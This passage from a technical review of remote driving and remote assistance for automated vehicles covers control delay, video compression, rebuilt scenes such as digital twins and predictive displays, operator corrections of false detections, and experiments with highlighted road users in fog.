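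This happens because the program keeps correcting late. Suppose the car drifts to the left. The program detects the drift late and steers right. By the time the video shows the car back in the middle of the lane, the real car has already crossed to the right-hand side and is still turning, so the program makes another late correction, this time to the left. If the delay is short, the swings shrink and the car settles, but beyond a certain delay they grow until the car leaves the road.

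In a textbook model of steering with delay, the car's distance *y* from the centre of the lane changes at the rate −*k* · *y*(*t* − *τ*), where *τ* is the total delay and *k* is the strength of the correction. The deviation dies away as long as *k* · *τ* is less than π/2, or about 1.57, and grows above that value. A real car is more complicated and tolerates less delay, but it has a similar threshold. In the model, a driver who corrects half as hard can tolerate twice the delay, which suggests gentler steering as a remedy.

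People do something like this without instruction, which is one reason not to apply Khalil and Kwon's percentages to human drivers. Lim's participants slowed down and kept their lane position at a 300 ms delay. People also look ahead and start to turn before a bend. The program could do little of either, and it did not drive well even with no added delay, spending about a twentieth of the time more than 2.3 metres from its reference path, which is over half the width of an ordinary lane.

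Comparing tracking errors between conditions can be misleading because the averages include only completed runs, and the worst runs crashed early. The error was 9.3 metres with 225 ms added to the video, but only 4.6 metres with 150 ms added to the video and 75 ms to the commands, even though fewer runs finished in the second condition. Khalil and Kwon point this out and report completion rates alongside the errors.

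This result matters most for a company that runs its driving software remotely, over a mobile connection. It is also a warning that human drivers may perform well in one test and much worse with slightly more delay.

### A sharper picture or an earlier one

A sharper picture can increase delay, because it needs more data and the uplink has limited capacity. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues put the typical capacity of a 4G connection at 3 to 8 Mbit/s. If a camera sends 20 frames a second over a 5 Mbit/s connection, video at 2 Mbit/s has 100 kilobits per frame, and each frame takes 20 ms to send. At 9 Mbit/s, each frame takes 90 ms to send, but a new one is ready every 50 ms, so frames queue up. After one second, the backlog would take 0.8 seconds to clear.

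Better compression can shrink the frames, but it also takes time. When Neumeier tried different ways of searching for movement between frames, the most thorough search cut the data rate from 352 to 340 kbit/s but slowed the encoder from 33 to 7 frames a second.

Most researchers had studied delay and picture quality separately, but Trautmannsheimer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich varied both. Twenty-five people, with an average age of 27, each made five drives in a simulator with three large screens. Every drive included situations that an automated driving system might not be able to handle, such as a box rolling into the road, passengers getting off a bus, a construction site, a broken traffic light and a faulty railway crossing. One drive had no added delay and video at 9,000 kbit/s. The other four combined 100 or 300 ms of added delay with video at 500 or 2,000 kbit/s.

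The simulator took 413 ms to show the result of a steering movement before the researchers added any delay, so total delays ranged from about 400 to 700 ms. The experiment therefore had no condition with a short delay.

The effects on driving were small:

- **Speed:** people drove more slowly in the worst combination than in the best case. With 300 ms and 2,000 kbit/s, their speed was equivalent to the best case to within 2 km/h. With 300 ms and 500 kbit/s the researchers could not show this.
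- **Steering:** people reversed the direction of the wheel more often with 300 ms added than with 100.
- **Crashes:** the estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 ms as with 100, but the uncertainty runs from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so the true effect could be nothing or very large. Picture quality made no detectable difference.
- **Workload:** only the best and worst cases differed, with more mental demand and effort in the worst.

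Trautmannsheimer and colleagues give most prominence to heart rate. They report that delay and poor video each raised it, that the two together raised it by less than the sum of their separate effects, and that future systems could monitor an operator's pulse for signs of overload. But the numbers in their results table contradict each other. Both heart rate and the time between heartbeats go up with delay, which is impossible because a faster pulse means shorter gaps. The baseline values are also inconsistent, since a pulse of 66 beats a minute leaves 0.91 seconds between beats and the table lists 0.65. The physiological findings are best left aside until the table is corrected.

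The researchers conclude that designers can treat delay and picture quality as largely independent settings. That conclusion is slightly too strong for an experiment with 25 people in which most of the driving effects were too small to detect. It also does not settle whether to accept more delay or a coarser picture when the connection is poor. The researchers' model puts the average speed at about 21 km/h with a sharp, delayed picture and 23 km/h with a coarse picture that arrives sooner, but none of the effects behind that difference was statistically significant.

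### A poor picture slows the driver

Another experiment from the same university gives a better idea of how a coarse picture affects reaction times. In *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues (2022) showed 34 people video clips recorded from a test car. In most of the clips, a ball rolled into the road from behind something, and participants had to brake as soon as they saw it. They kept one foot on the brake pedal throughout so that the time needed to move it there would not affect the results. Each clip appeared at one of five compression levels.

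At the two best levels of picture quality, which looked almost the same, people reacted in about 575 ms on average. At the middle level they took 607 ms, which was not significantly slower, though they rated the picture as worse. At the fourth level they took 729 ms and at the worst 939 ms, and one person missed a ball completely.

The worst picture therefore slowed the driver's reaction by about 360 ms, more than the longest delay that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels another five metres in that time before the driver touches the brake. On the 5 Mbit/s connection in the example above, cutting the video from 2,000 to 500 kbit/s would save 15 ms per frame. Heavy compression is worthwhile when the link would otherwise be congested, but on a link that can carry the better picture, it may well add more to the driver's reaction time than it saves in transmission.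 The two experiments used different quality settings, so this comparison shows the rough sizes of the effects but does not establish a general rule.

Hoffmann's participants were watching rather than driving, and they knew a ball was likely to appear. Several said its movement made it easy to spot even in a bad picture. A pothole or a dark object lying still would probably have been harder to spot.

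More data does not always help. In an online survey, Neumeier showed 70 people short clips of real traffic at five quality levels and asked whether they would trust themselves to drive with that picture. Participants accepted at least one level for eight of the ten scenes, with estimated minimum rates of 280 to 832 kbit/s. They rejected every level for the other two, which showed a suburb on a rainy night and a motorway in rain at dawn or dusk. The participants gave opinions and did not drive, and their answers were not entirely consistent. In two scenes they accepted a medium-quality picture but rejected the best one.

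Neumeier, Bajpai and colleagues (2022) also tried to ease this trade-off in *Data Rate Reduction for Video Streams in Teleoperated Driving*. They blurred everything except the lane ahead and important objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, before compressing the video. This cut the data rate by roughly 40%. In a survey that left out the two dark, rainy scenes, viewers accepted at least one version of each scene.

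The technique has two weaknesses. First, software has to identify the important parts of each frame, and the more accurate of the two detection programs took 325 ms per frame, which would cancel any time saved. The faster one took 19 ms but was far less accurate. Second, if the software fails to detect a pedestrian at the kerb, it blurs that pedestrian, and the remote driver loses detail where a human check would have been useful.

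### From the steering wheel to the stopped car

These experiments support keeping remote driving to low speeds and short delays, but their exact numbers call for some caution. Nearly all the participants who drove used a simulator, with a delay that stayed constant for long stretches, and many were young people recruited around universities. None of them faced a delay that jumped from 0.1 to 4 seconds, as one did on the Minneapolis network.

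Very little of this applies to a remote assistant who answers a query sent by a stopped car. The sudden failures happen because a remote driver keeps correcting a moving vehicle based on an old picture. When the car is standing still and its own software will do the driving, the assistant makes no such corrections, and an extra 300 ms only delays the answer slightly.

The trade-off between sharpness and delay is also much less severe for the assistant. If the assistant can wait one extra second, a 5 Mbit/s connection can deliver a still picture with 50 times the data of a single frame in the 2,000 kbit/s video. The assistant still needs video to interpret a gesture, but the car can record a few seconds and send them slightly late.

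Picture quality still matters, but the experiments tested how people brake for a ball, which is a poor test of a remote assistant's work. An assistant has to work out what a row of cones means or whom a police officer is waving at, and could answer quickly but wrongly. A useful experiment would show people such scenes at different picture qualities and count the correct answers, including correct refusals to let the car go because they could not see enough.

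## How a driving scene is rebuilt for a remote viewer, and what is lost

When a mobile network cannot carry a good picture of the road, a vehicle can send a description of the road instead, and a computer at the operator's desk can draw the scene from it. This idea predates robotaxis. *Real-Time Photorealistic Virtualized Reality Interface for Remote Mobile Robot Control* (Kelly, Capstick and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that combined laser measurements and video from a moving robot into a 3D model of its surroundings. The operator saw the robot from outside, as in a driving video game, with live video covering the model's surfaces.

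Later methods differ widely in how much data they need. For oversight, the more important difference is how much the vehicle's own software selects what the operator sees.

### Drawing the road from an object list

A digital twin is a computer model of a real place or machine that new measurements keep up to date. Kremer, Nourani-Vatani and Park (2023), in *A Digital Twin for Teleoperation of Vehicles in Urban Environments*, proposed using one for remote driving. A twin of a street scene works roughly like this:

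1. The vehicle sends its object list and its own position to the operator's computer.
2. The computer already holds a detailed 3D map of the street, so the vehicle does not have to send buildings, kerbs or lane markings.
3. For every object on the list, the computer picks a ready-made model, such as a saloon car or a walking figure, and places it on the map.
4. The computer draws the result from any viewpoint, such as the driver's seat or straight above, and starts again when the next list arrives.

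Sending the list of objects instead of video can greatly reduce the data. If each object takes 40 bytes, there is room for ten four-byte numbers: three for position, three for size, two for speed, one for heading and one for type and identity. With 100 objects and ten updates a second, the vehicle sends 100 × 40 × 10 = 40,000 bytes a second, or 0.32 Mbit/s. Four compressed camera feeds at 5GAA's rate need 32 Mbit/s, a hundred times as much.

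That estimate is somewhat low. 5GAA allows 4 Mbit/s for a list of 50 objects, which is 25 times as much per object and would leave room for error margins and predicted paths. Even at that rate, the list would need an eighth of the data that the four cameras need.

Ten updates a second may also be too few. *Digital Twin Enabled Teleoperated Driving Under Network Delay Using Ego Vehicle Tracking* (2023), by the same three researchers, suggests one update for every half metre of travel and a latency below 300 ms. Ten updates a second are frequent enough only up to 18 km/h. At 50 km/h the vehicle would have to send 28 a second, which raises the data rate for the 100 objects to about 0.9 Mbit/s. To need fewer updates, the researchers estimate how far the vehicle has moved despite the network delay. This significantly reduced the tracking error in a driving simulator.

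Kremer and colleagues' first system still sent video, but less of it, and filled in the rest from the twin. They ran both tests in a simulator, where traffic is usually more orderly than on a real street, so the results are better evidence of the data saved than of the picture's accuracy.

Replacing real vehicles with ready-made models removes much of the detail. *DrivIng* (2026), a collection of recorded drives for research, includes a digital twin of the entire 18-kilometre route. To replay the traffic, the software replaces each recorded vehicle with the closest-sized model of the same class. A dented van with its rear doors open would therefore appear as an intact van with its doors shut. The replay uses careful annotations of where everything was, but a live twin would rely on the vehicle's own detections and so would also include their errors.

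*A Query-Driven Communication-Efficient Digital Twins Design for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier digital twin systems that merge data from several vehicles, or from roadside cameras or lidar, to cover a single vehicle's blind spots. This is promising for oversight because a roadside camera may detect a pedestrian the car has missed. The paper criticizes these systems because the twin passively accepts whatever data the vehicles upload.

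### Sending the lidar points

A vehicle can send its lidar's point cloud instead of a list of objects. According to *Can We Remove the Ground?* (2024), a lidar with 64 lines produces about 100,000 points per frame. Each point has three coordinates and a value for how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. At four bytes per number and ten frames per second, the data rate is about 128 Mbit/s.

A point cloud needs no labels, which is an advantage for oversight. A child whom the software fails to detect still reflects laser pulses, and the operator may recognize the cluster of points as a person. But the picture is hard to read and has no colour, so a red traffic light looks the same as a green one.

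The point cloud is too big for most mobile connections, and every way of shrinking it loses detail or adds processing. Fezeu and colleagues used a grid of half-metre cubes and kept one point per cube. This takes only about 14 ms of computing, but it is so coarse that a standing adult may fit into a stack of four cubes and be reduced to four points. They also tried Draco, Google's compression software for 3D data, and found that the extra processing made it less suitable for remote driving than the grid.

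Another approach is to send only the most important points. In *Hybrid Point Cloud Semantic Compression for Automotive Sensors* (2021), a neural network labels every point so that the software can pick out the most valuable objects, typically pedestrians and vehicles, before Draco compresses them. This saves data, but a pedestrian with the wrong label may be left out, a risk that sending an unlabelled cloud avoids. Removing only the road surface is less drastic, but the software must not also remove a plank lying on the road.

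*Teleoperated Driving* (2025) examines how compressing a point cloud affects detection when software at the mobile mast, instead of in the vehicle, searches it for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Compression can then hide an object from both the software and any human viewing the same point cloud.

### Highlighting road users in a coarse picture

Donnelly, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *SEG-JPEG*, kept the camera picture but made it much coarser, and used software to highlight other road users. Their system, which they tested on an electric delivery vehicle in Oxford, treats each frame as follows:

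1. An image-recognition program finds the people, bicycles and vehicles in the frame and traces their outlines. This takes about 36 ms.
2. The software turns the picture grey and gives each outlined shape a reserved shade: 240 for a person, 200 for a bicycle and 160 for a vehicle, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).
3. It compresses the frame heavily as a JPEG, the common format for photographs, and sends it.
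4. The operator's computer recolours the reserved shades, so that people appear red, bicycles green and vehicles blue.

The shades are 40 steps apart because compression blurs the edges. The researchers rejected a smaller version of the recognition program, which took only 7 ms, because it made more mistakes.

The test vehicle drove around a university campus on a route of about 800 metres, with a large building between part of the route and the nearest mast. Where the signal was weakest, the 4G connection could carry 600 kbit/s before delays rose sharply. SEG-JPEG used 500 kbit/s to send ten frames a second, with a median glass-to-glass latency of 198 ms. Ordinary H.264 video was just as fast at the same data rate, but it became unusable once the vehicle moved. Like H.265, it mostly sends changes between frames, so when data is lost, errors accumulate, frames tear and pedestrians leave ghost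 images behind them. SEG-JPEG sends each frame complete, so a damaged frame does not affect the next.

This result is useful for weak connections, but 500 kbit/s is the rate for one camera. The vehicle had four cameras, which together would need 2 Mbit/s, more than three times what the connection could carry where it was weakest. The researchers also judged the pictures by eye and did not measure whether they helped operators notice more.

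Donnelly and colleagues point out that an operator can still see a pedestrian's arms and legs move, which a plain box would hide. An outline shows an arm stretched out to the side, but if one shade fills the whole figure, the face and a hand in front of the chest disappear. A car's brake lights and indicators would likewise disappear into its blue shape. Traffic lights lose their colour, although the operator may still be able to tell which lamp is lit.

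The grey picture is the best part of the design because if the program misses a pedestrian and doesn't highlight them in red, the operator can still see them.

### Redrawing a late picture from the car's present position

The simplest kind of predictive display draws on top of the delayed picture without changing it. *The Predictive Corridor* (Graf, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2020) describes a band as wide as the car that runs from the car's estimated present position to where it would stop if the operator braked hard. In a simulator with a total delay of 400 ms and a speed limit of 15 km/h, 32 people drove better with the band than without it.

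The band's length depends on how quickly the operator reacts. Graf and colleagues assumed 115 ms, which is far too short, since Hoffmann's participants took about 575 ms even with the best picture. In the extra 460 ms, a car at 15 km/h would travel 1.9 metres past the end of the band, which may be tolerable, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 6.4 metres past it.

More ambitious displays redraw the picture itself. Sharma, Calder and Rajamani (2026), in *Predictive Display for Teleoperation Based on Vector Fields Using Lidar-Camera Fusion*, do this in several steps:

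1. Software estimates the vehicle's present position and direction from satellite positioning and a gyroscope. These readings are tiny compared with a video frame, so they can arrive sooner.
2. It takes the lidar points that belong to the delayed camera picture and calculates where each would appear from the vehicle's present position.
3. The shift of each point gives an arrow on the picture. The points are sparse, so the software estimates the arrows for all the pixels in between.
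4. It moves every pixel along its arrow.

The size of the shift follows from geometry. In a basic camera model, an object *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *f* · *X* / *Z* pixels from the centre of the picture, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, a lamp post two metres to the side and ten metres ahead appears 200 pixels from the centre. At 50 km/h the car covers 4.2 metres in 300 ms, so the post is now 5.8 metres ahead and should appear about 345 pixels from the centre. The display has to move the post by 145 pixels, but a building 100 metres away hardly moves.

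Sharma and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of recorded drives by comparing each redrawn picture with the one the camera took at that moment. The redrawn pictures matched the camera's far more closely than the delayed ones did. But such comparisons usually average over the whole picture, and most of a street picture is road, buildings and sky, so a display could score well even if it put a pedestrian in the wrong place.

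Another way to redraw the scene is to build a continuous 3D surface from the lidar points, colour it from the last camera picture and view it through a virtual camera at the car's new position. The new view has holes where objects blocked the original camera's view. An image-repair program can fill them with plausible content, such as empty pavement, but it cannot detect whether somebody is standing there.

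A predictive display can correct quite accurately for the car's own motion, which the car can measure, but it has to estimate how everyone else has moved since the last picture. In 300 ms, a pedestrian at an ordinary walking pace moves about 40 centimetres, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h moves 4.2 metres. A display that corrects only for the operator's own car will show the oncoming car that much too far away. Software can reduce the error by assuming that everyone keeps the same speed and direction, but this fails when somebody brakes or turns. It also cannot show a child who has stepped out from behind a bus since the last picture.

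Work on other kinds of robots often avoids this problem by assuming that nothing moves. In *Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation*, Page, Susbielle and colleagues (2025) built a live 3D model from a drone's camera using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. The operator could look around the model at 30 frames a second, compared with one frame a second for an earlier system on the same laptop. However, the researchers assume that a place stays the same once the drone has mapped it. On a public road, that is true of the buildings but not the traffic. The drone must also still stream its images to the ground, where a computer builds the model.

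Programs that generate video might predict the traffic as well. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests ready-made video models for this purpose. It notes that earlier work on vehicles mostly drew aids over the picture, and that earlier generative systems had not been tested for how accurately they predict under delay in changing surroundings such as traffic. A danger is that a generated frame can look sharp while showing events that never happened, so the operator would not get the visual warning that a blurred or frozen picture gives.

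A predictive display needs the age of each video frame to handle variable delay. Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation*, designed a forecast video stream for the variable delays of 4G. If each frame carries the time the camera captured it, and the clocks at both ends agree, the software can calculate its age. But a 4-second delay like the one in Minneapolis is too long for the display to predict the scene reliably.

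### Steering a virtual car

A simulated scene can also change how the operator controls the car. *Safety of Autonomous Vehicles Using a Virtual Augmented Support Environment* (Magzimof and Spencer, 2022), a US patent owned by the remote-driving company Phantom Auto, describes a car that follows a virtual one.

When a car needs help, it sends its sensor data to a remote system, which builds a simulated copy of the surroundings and places a virtual car ahead of the real one. The real car's software treats the virtual car as a vehicle in front and follows it. The operator can steer the virtual car with a wheel and pedals, mark points on a touch screen for the software to connect, or replay a route that worked before, for example through the same roadworks. The virtual car can be slightly wider than the real one to leave a margin at obstacles. After the difficult stretch, the virtual car disappears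 and the automated driving system (ADS) resumes normal driving.

The virtual car responds to the steering wheel at once, so the operator does not have to wait for delayed video to see the effect of a movement. This gives the growing swings that crashed Khalil and Kwon's simulated car less chance to develop. The real car follows the path with its own steering and avoids obstacles on its own throughout. This would be remote assistance under the test Shi and colleagues propose, even though the operator uses a steering wheel.

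Only the virtual car responds quickly, and the traffic in the simulated scene is as delayed as before. The patent also describes redrawing the camera image as if seen from the virtual car's driving seat, some way ahead of the real camera. This makes distant things look closer, but it cannot add detail that the camera did not record or show what was behind an obstacle. A patent does not require a road test, so this one is evidence of a design but not of how well it works.

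*Remote Operation of Vehicles Using Immersive Virtual Reality Environments* (Huang, Gudadhe and colleagues, 2021), a patent from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a related idea. The operator wears a headset and sits in a virtual cockpit, which can make parts of the car that block the view transparent and show which way the wheels point. The cockpit is virtual, but the headset shows the surroundings through video from the car's cameras, either on virtual screens or as the view from the cockpit. The operator's commands can control the car directly or serve as suggestions, and the car can reject a command that would cause a collision.

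When the connection is weak, the car can send only the data for the direction in which the operator is looking. This greatly reduces the data sent, but the operator can no longer notice a cyclist approaching from the side through peripheral vision. If the operator turns to look, the request has to reach the car and the new pictures have to come back, so the operator sees an old view or none for at least one round trip.

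### What a drawing leaves out

When the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, the rebuilt scene shows the map's empty road where the pedestrian is. The operator can't see that anything is wrong, whereas a smeared lens or frozen pixels in a video feed would give them a reason to be careful.

The label that the software gives an object determines which model the computer draws, so a wrongly labelled object looks as clear to the operator as a correctly labelled one. If the software classifies somebody in a wheelchair as a cyclist, the operator sees a cyclist and expects a cyclist's speed and behaviour. If it classifies a school bus as a lorry, the operator sees a lorry and does not see the flashing lamps that tell other drivers to stop.

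The 40 bytes in the calculation above leave no room to record a wave, a glance, an indicator or a broken window. Engineers can add these one at a time, and one extra byte would record whether a car's indicators and brake lights are on. But someone has to think of each item beforehand and train the software to recognize it. *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle* (Feiler and Diermeyer, 2021) lists debris, lost cargo, packaging, small branches and steaming drain covers among the things that detection programs interpret badly. In a drawn scene, all of these may appear as the same kind of unlabelled box.

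A rebuilt scene can hide how uncertain the software is about what it has detected. Detection programs give each possible object a confidence score, and the software keeps those above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a shape that scores 0.51 appears on the operator's screen as a solid car, while one that scores 0.49 does not appear. The scene can also hide uncertainty about an object's position. A lidar often measures only the near side of a vehicle, so the software has to estimate how far back it extends, yet the drawn model has sharp edges on every side. A display could show doubtful objects as transparent or with blurred edges, which would add negligible data.

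**Changes to the road.** A twin draws the road from a stored map. Magzimof and Spencer note that roadworks can make a street very different from its map, with new lanes and signs. The twin would then show the old lanes, possibly with a few unexplained boxes where the cones are. This matters because roadworks are the sort of place where cars ask for help.

Some of these losses also affect video. Heavy compression can erase a hand gesture, and a camera with a very low frame rate may not capture a lamp's flashing. But video loses detail fairly indiscriminately, while a drawn scene loses whatever the vehicle's software could not interpret. If the software has requested help for that reason, the missing detail is what the remote viewer most needs to see.

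### When one error defeats both checks

Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in one encounter out of 100, or 10 in 1,000. If the operator sees only a drawn scene, all 10 misses remain, because the scene omits the same pedestrians (a common-cause error). With camera video and an 80% chance of noticing each of them, the operator would miss only 2 on average.

The chance that both miss is the chance that the software misses, multiplied by the chance that the human misses *when the software has*:

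- **Drawn scene only:** 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, or 10 in 1,000.
- **With video:** 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000.

The 80% is an assumption, and probably too high. The pedestrians that software misses are likely to be hard for people to see too, because they are in dark clothes, half hidden or in front of a low sun. If the operator notices only 40% of them, 6 in 1,000 are still missed, which is better than 10.

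The calculation also assumes that an operator is watching the display. If a company's staff only answer requests, the figure stays at 10 in 1,000 during normal driving with either kind of display. Video helps when the car has stopped for some other reason and the operator is about to let it continue.

The methods differ in whether they give the operator this chance:

| What the vehicle sends | Data rate | Can the operator see a pedestrian whom the software missed? |
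|---|---|---|
| Object list, 100 objects | 0.32 Mbit/s | No |
| SEG-JPEG, one camera | 0.5 Mbit/s | Yes, in grey and without a highlight |
| Ordinary compressed video, one camera | 8 Mbit/s | Yes |
| Lidar cloud, complete | 128 Mbit/s | Yes, as a cluster of points |
| Lidar cloud, labelled objects only | Depends on the scene | No |

Video doesn't show what the car has detected, which is a fair argument for reconstructed scenes. An operator who sees a pedestrian on video will naturally assume that the car has detected her too. Drawing boxes around detected objects on the video reveals mismatches that neither the video nor the reconstructed scene would show alone. A pedestrian without a box is a clear warning that the car hasn't detected her, and a box around nothing explains why the car has stopped.

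The video and the object list have to show the same moment. If the object list is 100 ms newer than the video, the box for an oncoming car at 50 km/h appears 1.4 metres away from the car's image, and the operator may mistake this gap for a detection error. The computer can use time stamps to align the two, delaying whichever arrives first.

Sending an object list along with the video from four cameras adds only 0.32 Mbit/s to 32 Mbit/s, or 1%, so replacing the video with the list is worthwhile only when the connection cannot carry video. Donnelly and colleagues suggest switching between formats, using good video when the network allows it and SEG-JPEG when it does not. A drawn scene could similarly serve as a last resort, but the operator would need to be able to tell which kind of picture is on the screen.

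Even a poor connection can usually carry a photograph if the car is standing still. On a 500 kbit/s link, the object list takes 320 kbit/s, and the remaining 180 can send a 100-kilobyte picture in about four and a half seconds. So there seems to be little reason to make a remote assistant decide from a drawing alone unless the connection is almost lost. A remote driver cannot wait that long for each picture, so on a weak network they may have to choose between using a drawn scene and stopping the car.

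### Correcting what the car has detected

In perception modification, a remote operator marks a detection as false or harmless. This is the most direct use of a display that shows both the video and the software's detections. Feiler and Diermeyer developed the technique because of a trade-off in object detection. If engineers lower the confidence threshold, the software misses fewer real objects but reports more that do not exist. A missed object can cause a crash, so engineers have to set the threshold low and accept that the car will sometimes stop for an object that isn't there.

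*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) describes a car stopping in one case for a smoking manhole cover, which it could safely drive over, and in another for a concrete barrier that has fallen off a lorry. In the manhole case, the car stopped after 6 seconds, requested help at 31 seconds and was driving by itself again at 78 seconds.

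In Feiler and Diermeyer's version, the operator draws the outline as a polygon, and the display also shows the lidar points and the car's planned path. The system starts in a planning mode, which shows the path the car would take without moving it. If the operator confirms, the software tags every detection inside the polygon as "ignored" and the car drives on. The car does its own planning and steering, and it still reacts to everything outside the polygon.

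The correction has to change both the object list and the occupancy grid, a map that divides the ground into small cells and marks each as free or occupied. A false obstacle may be in either or both, and if the operator clears it from only one, the car stays where it is.

The researchers tested this in a simulator with false obstacles in the list, in the grid and in both. They also tested a false obstacle one metre in front of a real object, and a correct detection. The operator could free the car when the obstacle was false and recognized when the car was right to stop. These tests show that the mechanism works, but the simulated car was simple and could only drive straight ahead, and the researchers report no error rates. They expect the technique to be less work for the operator than remote driving, but leave testing this to later studies.

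The polygon creates a new risk because it covers a piece of road, not just one false object. If a child runs into that area after the operator has confirmed, the software detects the child but ignores the detection. Only the operator can then stop the car, by withdrawing the polygon. Suppose the picture takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes one second to react, and the command and brakes take another 0.3 seconds. At 10 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres before it starts to slow down. At 30 km/h, it travels 12.5 metres.

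This is why Feiler and Diermeyer want a speed limit and make the operator responsible for watching the marked area. They correctly point out that the network delay does not affect the car's own software. Inside the marked area, however, that software no longer protects anyone. For a few metres the operator has to avoid collisions, with all the delays of remote driving, although the task officially counts as assistance.

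A safer design might ignore only the detection the operator has judged false, and brake for anything that enters the area later. This would work well for a plastic bag lying still, but steam from a manhole keeps changing shape. The software may report it as a new object every second, so the car would keep stopping. Designers who want the car to get past will be tempted to make it ignore the whole area.

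Other corrections are less dangerous. Majstorović and colleagues write that the operator can also mark an area as an obstacle, and a mistake there only makes the car stop or go around unnecessarily. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) mentions extending perception modification to other properties of an object, to the map, to the drivable area and to the predicted movements of other road users. An operator could then tell the car that the vehicle in front is parked rather than waiting at a light. The car could overtake it while still treating it as an obstacle.

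However a company rebuilds the scene, the operator needs a view that does not come from the object list they are correcting. In a scene drawn only from that list, a smoking manhole cover and a concrete barrier could appear as identical boxes, and the operator would have to guess which one the car can drive over.

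## Experiments comparing rebuilt scenes with camera video

Rebuilt scenes leave things out, and so does camera video when there is fog or when the ground beside the wheels is out of view. Researchers have compared what people notice, how well they drive and how hard they find the work with each kind of picture. Few of these experiments remove the camera video entirely. Most add something to it, such as boxes around other road users or a second view from above. Several use simulated cameras positioned in mid-air, so they are in effect testing a rebuilt scene that has no errors.

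### Boxes around road users in fog

The clearest benefit appeared in an experiment with a simulated junction at the German Aerospace Center. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness and mental workload*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people to act as remote assistants for a driverless shuttle bus. The bus has to turn left at a city junction with two lanes in each direction. It normally receives the state of the traffic light by radio, but the signal has failed, so it stops and requests help.

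Participants watched the oncoming traffic, which had right of way, waited for a gap and pressed a button to start the turn. The cars came at 40 km/h in groups of five to twelve per lane, with gaps of different lengths between groups. Each person made the decision 24 times, twice for each combination of camera position (three options), weather (clear, or fog with 25 metres of visibility) and video (with or without three-dimensional boxes drawn around road users).

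The averages over all three camera positions were as follows. The clear-weather rows are calculated from the overall averages in the paper.

| Condition | Collisions per turn | Distance to nearest oncoming vehicle | Self-rated situation awareness (−14 to 46) | Mental demand (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no boxes | 0.11 | 27.2 m | 24.7 | 10.7 |
| Clear, boxes | 0.12 | 26.9 m | 26.5 | 10.3 |
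| Fog, no boxes | 0.41 | 18.8 m | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Fog, boxes | 0.11 | 26.3 m | 23.9 | 12.5 |

(The paper describes the collision rate as a percentage of trials, but some individual values reach 1.5, so a single turn must have been able to count more than once.)

The boxes made practically no difference to safety in clear weather, but in fog they reduced collisions to the clear-weather level. A car at 40 km/h covers 25 metres in 2.25 seconds, which is probably less time than the bus needs to turn. Without the boxes, then, participants in fog could not tell whether a gap was long enough, however carefully they looked, because the video did not contain that information.

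People took longer to decide with boxes, averaging 28.3 seconds compared with 23.5 without them. Schrank and colleagues suggest that participants waited until they had accounted for everyone on the road, or that the boxes took extra effort to process. Fog had no significant effect on how long people took to send the bus across, even though they could see far less.

The collision rates may reflect the laboratory setting more than the performance of remote assistants. Even in clear weather, there was about one collision for every nine turns, which would be unacceptable in a real transport service. Nobody was hurt in these collisions, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have turned when they knew it was unsafe. The differences between displays are more useful than the rates themselves.

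The awareness score is also weaker evidence than the collisions. It comes from SART, a questionnaire in which people rate themselves. The score is *understanding* − (*demand* − *supply*), where demand is how much attention the scene requires and supply is how much the person can give it. Fog makes a scene more demanding, so it lowers the score even if the person understands the scene just as well.

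The experiment repeats an earlier one from the same laboratory, in which 34 people supervised the same left turn (Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2025, *Improving road user perception in adverse weather*). The boxes reduced collisions and improved situation awareness in that experiment too, particularly in fog, and people rated the display as more usable. The effect therefore looks real, though both results come from one group and one simulated junction.

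### Were the boxes always right?

Schrank and colleagues do not describe any missing, false or misplaced boxes in the 2026 experiment. A simulator has the exact position of every car it draws, so it can put a box around each one even in thick fog, whereas a real vehicle has to detect the cars first. Schrank, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), in *Boosting Perception of Relevant Road Users Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, say that ordinary vehicle sensors can supply the data for the boxes. That is true in principle, but Schrank and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that fog restricts what those sensors detect. A real system is therefore likely to get the boxes wrong in the conditions where they are most useful.

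The scenario is also slightly odd because a bus that can detect every oncoming vehicle through fog and measure its speed has most of what it needs to choose the gap itself. A real bus would be more likely to request help because its detections were uncertain, and the boxes showing them would then be doubtful too.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how well participants could spot pedestrians. Pedestrians and cyclists crossed the junction only while cars were passing, so a participant who picked a good gap between the cars could more or less ignore them.

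So the results show how much boxes can help when they are perfect, which is a good argument for developing them. But a fleet operator can't tell from these results whether its staff will be safer with the boxes its own software draws.

### Boxes on a picture that is already clear

The evidence for using boxes is much weaker without fog. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, ran an online experiment in which 114 people watched seven simulated scenes of a stopped driverless vehicle. In one, a lorry stood beside a construction site and pedestrians crossed in front of it. In another, an oncoming car partly hid a cyclist. One group saw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, another saw the vehicles and pedestrians coloured in, a third saw both, and the rest saw plain video.

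The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness, trust or how well they felt they understood the system. Average scores for understanding ranged from 3.08 to 3.18 on a five-point scale. Most groups had 25 to 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also used the same self-rating questionnaire for awareness. But the result fits the clear-weather rows from the junction, where boxes also made very little difference.

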